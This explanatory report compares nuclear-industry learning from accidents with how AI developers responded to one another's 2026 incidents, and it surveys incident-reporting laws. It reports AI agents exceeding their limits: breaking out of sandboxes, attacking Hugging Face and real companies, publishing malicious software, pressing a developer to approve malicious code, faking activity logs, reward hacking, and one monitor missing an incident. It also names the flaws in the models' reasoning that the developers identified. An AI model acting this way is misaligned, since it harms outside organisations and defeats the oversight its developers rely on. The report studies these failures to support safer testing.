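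Differences in reactor design did not explain everything that went wrong at Chernobyl. The operators had also disabled safety systems and carried on with a badly planned test, and a reactor's physics does not prevent operators from doing that. Eleven months after the accident, the NRC closed Peach Bottom because operators had been sleeping on duty.

In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, tests at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant of the same type, revealed the fault in the control rods. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 1992 that the designers had told other plants about the fault and planned changes, but had not made them, and that Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger. The case has much in common with Davis-Besse, but Ignalina belonged to a state monopoly rather than a private market, so competition evidently did not stop the Soviet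 warning.

In 1989, operators responded to the accident by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which exchanges event reports and sends teams of foreign operators to inspect plants. WANO was modeled on INPO but lacked several of INPO's means of pressure. No single regulator backed it, its members had no common insurer, and its inspections were voluntary for two decades. Place told Gallier that INPO has only in the last few years been helping WANO adopt something like INPO's continuous monitoring.

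### Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of 27 December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes at Blayais, a nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary in western France. The water flooded underground rooms and disabled some of the pumps that two of the reactors would have needed in an emergency. The operators cooled the reactors safely. Électricité de France then reassessed flood protection at all its plants and raised defences where it found them inadequate.

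On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for less than 6 metres. Seawater flooded the emergency generators and the electrical switchgear, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down.

James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that the accident might not have happened if Japan had followed international practice, including the flood protection that European operators had improved after Blayais. Seawater can disable pumps and switchgear whether it comes from a storm or a tsunami, and watertight doors work in either case. The flood at Blayais was therefore relevant to Japanese plants, even though a storm on an estuary has little to do with the chance of a tsunami.

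TEPCO also had warnings closer to home, so distance from France is not a sufficient explanation. In 1991 a leaking seawater pipe flooded a basement at Fukushima Daiichi and knocked out an emergency generator. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a civil-engineering society to study the method and built no additional protection in the meantime.

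The parliamentary commission blamed a regulator too close to the companies it supervised. It also found that the regulator had learned from the United States about emergency measures adopted after the 2001 terrorist attacks, including ways to cool a reactor without power, but had not passed them on to Japanese operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report stressed the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale could not happen. In both explanations, the failure came after the information had arrived, so more event reports from WANO would probably have been filed and not acted on, like the 2008 calculation.

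The calculation may seem more convincing now than it did then. It depended on a government forecast that some seismologists disputed, and Japanese courts have given weight to their disagreement. In March 2025 the Supreme Court let stand the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, and in June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order that former executives pay the company about ¥13 trillion. But a court has to decide whether a person should have foreseen a particular wave, while an engineer deciding whether to move a generator uphill can act on a much lower probability.

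After Fukushima, WANO's members agreed to more frequent inspections, at least every four years. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre after Russia invaded Ukraine, Place told Gallier, and INPO has lent staff to help Paris with the extra plants. Another centre is under development in Shanghai.

### New competitors and a changing regulator

The conditions that made INPO possible in 1979 have weakened. Dozens of companies now want to sell new kinds of reactor, and they compete for investors. Place said that they want to protect their designs, and that INPO is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some of them just to be able to talk. INPO has had little contact with some firms developing very small reactors. Some developers are also seeking authorization from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, and as of January INPO had not decided what its role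 would be in those cases.

Place argued that experience with large water-cooled reactors is relevant even to a newcomer that can reasonably say its reactor is different, because the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often much the same and people make mistakes at any plant. He also warned that a serious event at a newcomer's plant would create trouble for the whole industry.

The critic Devanney describes INPO as a monopoly controlled by big utilities that don't want competitors, and says a plant's dues are about as much as its liability insurance premium. His complaint about cost deserves some attention, since INPO's members pass the cost of its caution on to their customers. But a newcomer's accident would also hurt the big utilities, which gives them a reason to want newcomers to join.

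A presidential order of May 2025 called for reform of the NRC, and NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) set out how the industry wants the agency to become more "deployment-oriented". Place said that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed and that the orders had, if anything, made INPO's work more important. If the NRC becomes slower to close badly run plants, INPO will have to persuade their operators to improve without the threat that eventually worked at Peach Bottom.

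## How AI developers responded to one another's incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its AI models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This happened during a test involving hacking. The models were working in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from real systems, and got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

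Good Morning America reported that two models were responsible for the incident, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote of hundreds of agents. Both accounts can be right, because an agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task on its own, and a developer can run many copies at once. According to Mills, the agents coordinated on a message board and attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen.

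The other frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, then had to decide whether this could have happened to them. They had good reason to think so, because they also test their models on hacking exercises before release, usually with the normal safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities.

### One testing vendor, four developers

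Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI itself acknowledged a separate group of incidents, in which their models had reached real organizations' systems during tests. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, had built all of these tests.

In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a made-up company's machines. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left the test machines connected to the real internet. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

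The models that attacked Hugging Face had to break out of a closed sandbox, but nobody had closed the sandbox in Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the later incidents are therefore a lesson about managing suppliers, because they came from one badly configured test environment. They would have been a lesson about what AI can do if four companies had independently lost control of four models. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

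| Developer and event | Discovery | What prompted the search | Disclosure | Changes made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face | By 21 July | OpenAI's own incident | 21 July | In September, a pause in training its most capable models until it had more safeguards |
| Anthropic: three incidents in Irregular's tests, the earliest in April | 23–24 July | OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July | New monitors, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside evaluators |
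| Anthropic: a fourth incident, from January | August | Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer | After 31 August | A search of about 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI: a model reached a live website in an Irregular test | Date not public | Not public | By August | None specific to this case, apparently |
| Meta: a model broke into a real company in an Irregular test | Date not public | Probably notice from Irregular | Early August | None, apparently |
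| Google: three break-ins in May in Irregular's tests | Probably late July | Probably notice from Irregular | 18 September, after press enquiries | Work with Irregular on changes to its testing |

Another incident belongs to neither group. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer did not approve it.

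### Two days from disclosure to search

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organizations on 27 July, then published its findings on 30 July. The two organizations it reached had noticed nothing, and Irregular had not known about the open connection.

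Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found attacks on outsiders in six of them. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

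This is unusually direct evidence that one company acted on another's failure. Researchers who study accident rates have to infer learning from a decline in those rates, but here Anthropic named the event that prompted it to act and gave the dates. Its account of its motive deserves some caution, since it had an interest in appearing proactive. Still, the oldest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and it is hard to think of another reason Anthropic would have found it that week.

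OpenAI's incident also influenced where Anthropic looked. Anthropic searched hacking evaluations for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment, using an AI agent to find the relevant records. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to review the incidents. Anthropic then found the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

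Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, though it depends on how well one Claude model can judge other models' transcripts. In separate trials, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the model's environment as simulated.

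### Anthropic's list of differences

Anthropic ended its July post by commending OpenAI for publishing and then listing reasons why its own incidents were "quite different". This resembles distancing through differencing, but the list should be judged, like any other, by whether each difference removes a cause of the failure.

A break-in of this kind needs three things to happen:

P(model reaches the internet) × P(model attacks a real system) × P(nobody stops it in time)

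Anthropic's first difference was that it found the incidents through its own review, before the affected organizations noticed them. That is to its credit, but all three terms remain. If anything, the victims' failure to notice suggests that the third term was high.

The second difference was that OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw, whereas Claude used an open path to the internet. This affects the remedy, since Anthropic could close the path by checking the configuration. But an open path also makes it easier for a model to reach the internet, so Anthropic's tests do not look safer than OpenAI's on this account.

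Third, Anthropic judged its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, and an alignment failure is when a model acts against what its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. If so, the second term would fall sharply once the instructions were accurate.

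Finally, Anthropic pointed out that its newest model had stopped when it recognized that a system was real. This would be the most relevant difference if the model did so reliably, but Anthropic warned in the same post that three isolated incidents were too few to show that newer models behave better.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its explanation

In a later and much longer assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned after all. It identified two faults, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it had been willing to cause harm in order to finish its task.

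The most worrying evidence concerned Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took those statements at face value. Its researchers later showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

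The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the new evidence. Adding an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing its original route, although in 22% of replays it then searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

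Reminding the model which systems were part of the exercise had a similar but short-lived effect. The model stopped 90% of the time immediately after the reminder and 40% of the time three turns later.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it because the names matched. Anthropic called this reckless because the model almost never checked. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

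The replays also weakened the last item on the July list. The internal research model had stopped its attack in the actual incident but continued it in most replays, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. As with the safe Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash, one good result could not show how reliably the same danger would be avoided.

Anthropic's assessment is limited because its replays were simulations, AI graders classified most of the results, and the methods for inspecting a model's internal state gave only weak evidence. Anthropic also could not find a single cause in the models' training. But the main finding does not depend on knowing what Mythos 5 believed, because stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did.

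The July explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the break-ins required both the open connection and the models' behaviour, and calling them operational failures directed attention to the connection, which was easier to fix. If a future model finds its own way out, as OpenAI's did, a corrected configuration will not help, and the outcome will depend on what the model does next.

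The Anthropic runs still differed from the Hugging Face incident in some ways. Each involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done. These differences are good reasons to expect less damage from such an incident than from hundreds of agents working together, but weaker reasons to expect fewer incidents.

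### Google's case of mistaken identity

Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. In one case its Gemini model guessed passwords until it entered a real company's protected system, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (Sabin and McKay, 2026) relays the *Journal*'s report that a fictional target shared its name with a real company.

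Google gave two reasons for not calling this misalignment, according to reporting by The Verge relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). The model had misidentified the websites as part of the test, which Google called "mistaken identity", and it stopped in all three cases once it detected that they were not. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had acted appropriately. Google therefore saw no need to tell the public.

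The first part of Google's explanation is close to the one Anthropic gave in July and later withdrew. It relies on what the model appeared to believe, and McKay points out that outsiders can hardly verify a model's account of its own actions. Google may have better evidence, but it does not appear to have published transcripts or experiments like Anthropic's. Gemini may also have been less biased than Mythos 5. Anthropic's findings show what Google would need to check, but they do not refute Google's explanation.

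The second part is a relevant difference, because a model that stops does less harm than one that continues. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, so its stopping does little to reduce the chance of a break-in. Three cases are also weak evidence of how reliably it would stop. A model that stopped only 37% of the time would still stop in all three cases about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

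Google and Anthropic also seem to disagree about when a mistaken assumption is reckless. Anthropic considered it reckless for Opus 4.7 to assume, without checking, that a real company with the right name was a permitted target. Google treated what looks like a similar assumption as an honest error. Google's view has some merit, since a human tester sent to attack a named company might make the same mistake. But few human testers would start guessing passwords without first asking whether they had the right address.

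Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* objects to this way of excusing a model, though it discusses OpenAI's case. It accepts that OpenAI's models were in some sense doing what they had been told, but argues that misalignment was always going to look like that. On this view, showing that a model was pursuing its assigned task does not excuse it, because the harm comes from how far it will go to complete the task. The argument is persuasive about the models that kept going after signs that their targets were real, but less so about a model that stops at the first clear sign.

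Even if Google was right about misalignment, its silence kept useful evidence from other developers. By August they knew from Anthropic's post that Irregular's tests had been open to the internet. Google's account would have added little about the vendor, but it would have given them evidence about whether another company's model, with different training, behaved in the same way. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, told the *Journal* that Google seemed to be hiding behind the customs of vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a security flaw often tell only those affected until someone has fixed it. Google had informed the three companies and, reportedly, the federal government.

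### Meta's contractor and OpenAI's one-off

Meta gave a shorter account. Its model was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed the model onto the internet and that the incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyberattack.

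Both statements distinguish Meta's incident from the one at Hugging Face. The first matters for the remedy, for the same reason that Anthropic's open path does. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that can get into a real company's systems by simple means will probably have more opportunities to do so than one that needs an unusual flaw. Neither statement explains why the model attacked the wrong company, and Meta does not appear to have published an analysis of why it did.

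Mills's sources said that some of OpenAI's own staff also saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. They expected later incidents to be less severe because controls had improved, the testing had been unusual, and the model involved had not been released.

Better controls could remove a cause of the incident if they work. The model being unreleased is a poor reason to discount the incident, because many evaluations are meant to test models before release. Anthropic's research model was also unreleased. The unusual testing might matter, but other developers cannot judge that without knowing what was unusual about it.

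Other facts in Mills's article suggest that the incident was not isolated. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including sandbox escapes and agents that created message boards. OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

The number of incidents is less alarming given that developers run a very large number of tests and deliberately provoke some of this behaviour. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Most of the incidents under investigation had caused no known harm. The Hugging Face break-in may therefore have been an exceptionally severe result of common behaviour.

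OpenAI treated the problem as unresolved in September, when it paused training on its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The doubts of some unnamed employees are weak evidence of what the company believed. They matter mainly because a rival that wanted to dismiss the incident could hardly find a better reason.

### Which changes count as learning from a rival

Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and Anthropic says it told Irregular on 27 July. If both are right, the warning probably went from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and then to Google and Meta. One developer's study of a rival's incident would then have led to industry-level learning through a shared supplier. This sequence is an inference, because nobody has published the dates on which Irregular told each company.

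Anthropic described most of its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. By then it had its own incidents to learn from, and many of the changes would have made sense even if it had not known about the Hugging Face incident.

| Change | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| Anthropic searched its past evaluations | OpenAI's incident |
| Anthropic strengthened its sandboxes against escape | OpenAI's incident |
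| Anthropic built tests based on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's incident |
| Anthropic set rules for outside evaluators | Mainly its own incidents |
| Google worked with Irregular on its testing | Notice from the vendor |
| Google disclosed its incidents | Press enquiries |
| Anthropic overhauled its training environments in April | Its own earlier problems |
| Google DeepMind built monitors for its coding agents | Plans that predate July |

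Anthropic's stronger sandboxes are the clearest case of a lasting change. Claude had not broken out of a sandbox in the July incidents, so Anthropic's own experience gave it reason to check configurations, write clearer instructions and monitor the runs. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had also shown the need to harden the sandbox itself. It moved its high-risk hacking evaluations to more strongly isolated machines and used unreleased models to search those machines for weaknesses.

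Anthropic built simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, using details that OpenAI had published. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that cheating during training can make a model willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task, but it did not conclude that such cheating caused the Hugging Face incident.

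For its later assessment, Anthropic built another set of tests, including one based on parts of the Hugging Face attack and one that recreated Anthropic's own problem, with an open internet connection and no permitted way to complete the task. In the second test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic has since added tests of these behaviours to its pre-release checks. OpenAI made part of this work possible by publishing technical detail. A rival could not have built tests from OpenAI's official lesson alone, which was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

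The new rules cover every outside organization that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the evaluator must cut the sandbox off from the internet and confirm this before each evaluation. Before the real test begins, it should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox under close supervision. It should check that the exercise is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another. The evaluator should instruct the model not to use the internet, not just tell it that it has no access. It must also monitor each run in real time and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

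Most of these rules correspond to something that went wrong in Irregular's tests, so they are mainly lessons from Anthropic's own experience. They could still help Anthropic's competitors. If Irregular adopts the same practices for all its customers, Google's and Meta's models will also run in safer conditions.

Some changes that might look like responses to the Hugging Face disclosure in July began before it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor that had analysed about one million coding tasks. DeepMind said that most of the events the monitor flagged came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not hostile intent, and Google later explained Gemini's break-ins in much the same way. Anthropic had also begun a company-wide security effort in April and frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It admitted that this work had overlooked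 evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, a gap that OpenAI's incident brought to its attention.

Developers may have published because it was safer to do so once another company had. OpenAI had received the worst headlines, and a company that came second with milder incidents could expect less criticism. This may have made it easier for Anthropic to publish on 30 July, but it does not explain Anthropic's search a week earlier, when the company did not yet know that it had anything to disclose. It also does not explain why Google kept quiet for seven weeks after Anthropic's post, even though Meta had also come forward in that time.

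Fear of embarrassment is harder to rule out as a motive for Anthropic's search. After 21 July, any developer could expect reporters to ask whether its models had done the same thing. Managers who search their records for that reason are still responding to another firm's failure, but the change may not last once reporters lose interest.

Press pressure explains Google's disclosure better than it explains the repairs. The public learned of Google's incidents because of the *Journal*. But Irregular, the vendor, said on 18 September that it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks earlier, so it had probably closed the connection by the time the *Journal* called.

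### Developers that published no review

Neither xAI nor Microsoft appears to have published a review of its past evaluations in response to these incidents. They may have searched privately and found nothing, they may not have used Irregular's tests, or they may not have looked. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it searched, so if a developer has not searched, having heard of no problems is weak evidence that there were none.

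No Chinese developer appears to have published such a review either, although Moonshot had an incident to examine. In August the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox during a hacking test. The firm thought the model lacked sufficient controls, according to the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). 衡宇 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* that the model used its internet access to look up answers and attacked nobody.

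Frontier Security and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed about who was at fault. The sandbox was part of the institute's free testing toolkit, and Frontier Security said it had used the default settings. The institute called the firm's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said users had to configure the toolkit for their own needs. Frontier Security accepted that the sandbox had a weakness but argued that Kimi K3 had exploited it because the model lacked guardrails that other advanced models usually have. That comparison is hard to accept, because models from four American developers had reached the internet in tests and then entered real organizations' systems.

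Moonshot has less control over such incidents than its American rivals do, because anyone can download Kimi K3. Moonshot can change how it trains the next version, but it cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

### A quieter failure in 2025

An earlier failure at OpenAI left much less for its competitors to search for than the break-ins, which had left victims and detailed logs. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and sometimes encouraged users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

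In its explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not measured flattery directly. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial had liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

None of OpenAI's rivals seems to have announced that it changed its own testing because of GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic and OpenAI did test the safety of each other's models that summer, and Anthropic looked for flattery among other behaviours. But Anthropic was already interested in flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, had found it in five AI assistants. The later tests are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic learned anything from OpenAI's mistake.

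Flattery is also harder to look for than a break-in. Anthropic could search its records for contact with outside computers, which either happened or did not, but flattery is a matter of degree, and users often like it. OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rival that did not train its models on such ratings would have lacked one of the causes, but it would still have needed to find out whether its pre-release checks could detect a model that flattered too much.

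## Channels for sharing incidents between AI developers

Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins in July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its own. By then the two companies had been in a private agreement to share safety information for sixteen months. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also used that agreement to inform Anthropic, but Anthropic said the public announcement prompted its search.

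### What developers share voluntarily

The private agreement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members may share three kinds of information:

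- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously

The agreement never requires a member to share information. Anything a member does share goes only to the other members, who may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their evaluations. The agreement does not appear to provide for anyone to investigate an incident.

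A model that breaks out of a sandbox would fit the third category. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests fits less well, because a contractor's set-up was at fault, not a model or an attacker. Yet Google and Meta could have used this kind of routine operational detail.

The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found that the details of how members use the agreement are unclear. INPO keeps its reports secret too, but it sends inspectors to check whether plants have acted on them.

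A second scheme would admit many more companies. On 4 August 2026, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out the draft principles. Organizations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, affected outsiders would get prompt notice, and participants would analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use, and no single vendor could control its findings. The proposal was still open for comment in August.

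Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part of incident sharing, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit such events, because there may be no faulty code to patch when a model uses access it should not have had.

Public databases already accept reports from anyone. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI set up, holds more than 2,000 reports that rivals can read without becoming members. But most describe harm from products in use. A break-in during a private test is recorded only if the developer or the victim discloses it, and no company has to respond to an entry.

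Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Such tests let a company learn of a fault in its model directly from a competitor, without waiting for an accident. However, a competitor testing a released model can't examine the developer's sandboxes, monitoring or contractors, where several of the failures of 2026 began.

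The remaining channel is publication by the company itself. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anyone can read such disclosures, but the company decides what to include and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about a breach of one of its websites, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized.

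### What the law requires in December 2026

Two laws now oblige developers to report some incidents, and two more start at the beginning of 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | In force |
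| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office, which may pass it to other officials | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Start in 2027 |
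| US federal reporting process | AI developers, with no law behind it | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Being designed |
| Practices from NIST and two other federal agencies | Any developer that chooses to | Control incidents and near misses | None binding | The three agencies | Published, voluntary |

None of these rules requires anyone to send the lesson to the developer's rivals.

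The European Union asks for the fullest account of an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists what a developer must supply under the code of practice, including the chain of events, the evidence, the response and a root-cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. Developers report data on near misses only when it is connected to a serious incident. They update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Following the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

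Under the EU rules, the developer investigates its own incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in meets the EU AI Act's definition of a reportable incident, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

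The uncertainty already affects which incidents companies report to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about agents that had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, or about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason, since it said publicly that it could not confirm its agents had tried to exploit flaws at RubyGems. But a vague threshold lets a company report its best-known incident and omit those that nobody else knows about.

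The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after judging what they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the details. The answers may establish whether the companies broke the rules, but their rivals will not necessarily see them.

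**California.** SB 53 has a narrower trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
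3. A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An official from the state's emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three categories clearly don't fit. The fourth comes closer, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking. But the state would also have to decide how much that behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to do for one break-in.

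Legislators deliberately made the definition this narrow. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Most near misses therefore fall outside the law.

A rival would learn little even from a qualifying report. The report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require an analysis of causes, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature an anonymized yearly summary. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the first summary may be nearly empty.

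California's attorney general has separately opened an investigation into the break-in. He can find out whether OpenAI broke the law, which is a different question from what other developers should change.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents but doesn't greatly widen the range of incidents that must be reported. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to New York choosing which models to cover by the computing power and money spent on training. They would instead base coverage on how independently a system acts and which tools it can use. They also point out that the developer of an openly downloadable model often cannot see what happens to the copies, so requiring only developers to report will miss incidents involving those copies.

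At the end of November 2026, no US federal law clearly required AI developers to report a breakout. Members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation and reporting, on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). In October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately, although it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building the reporting system. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

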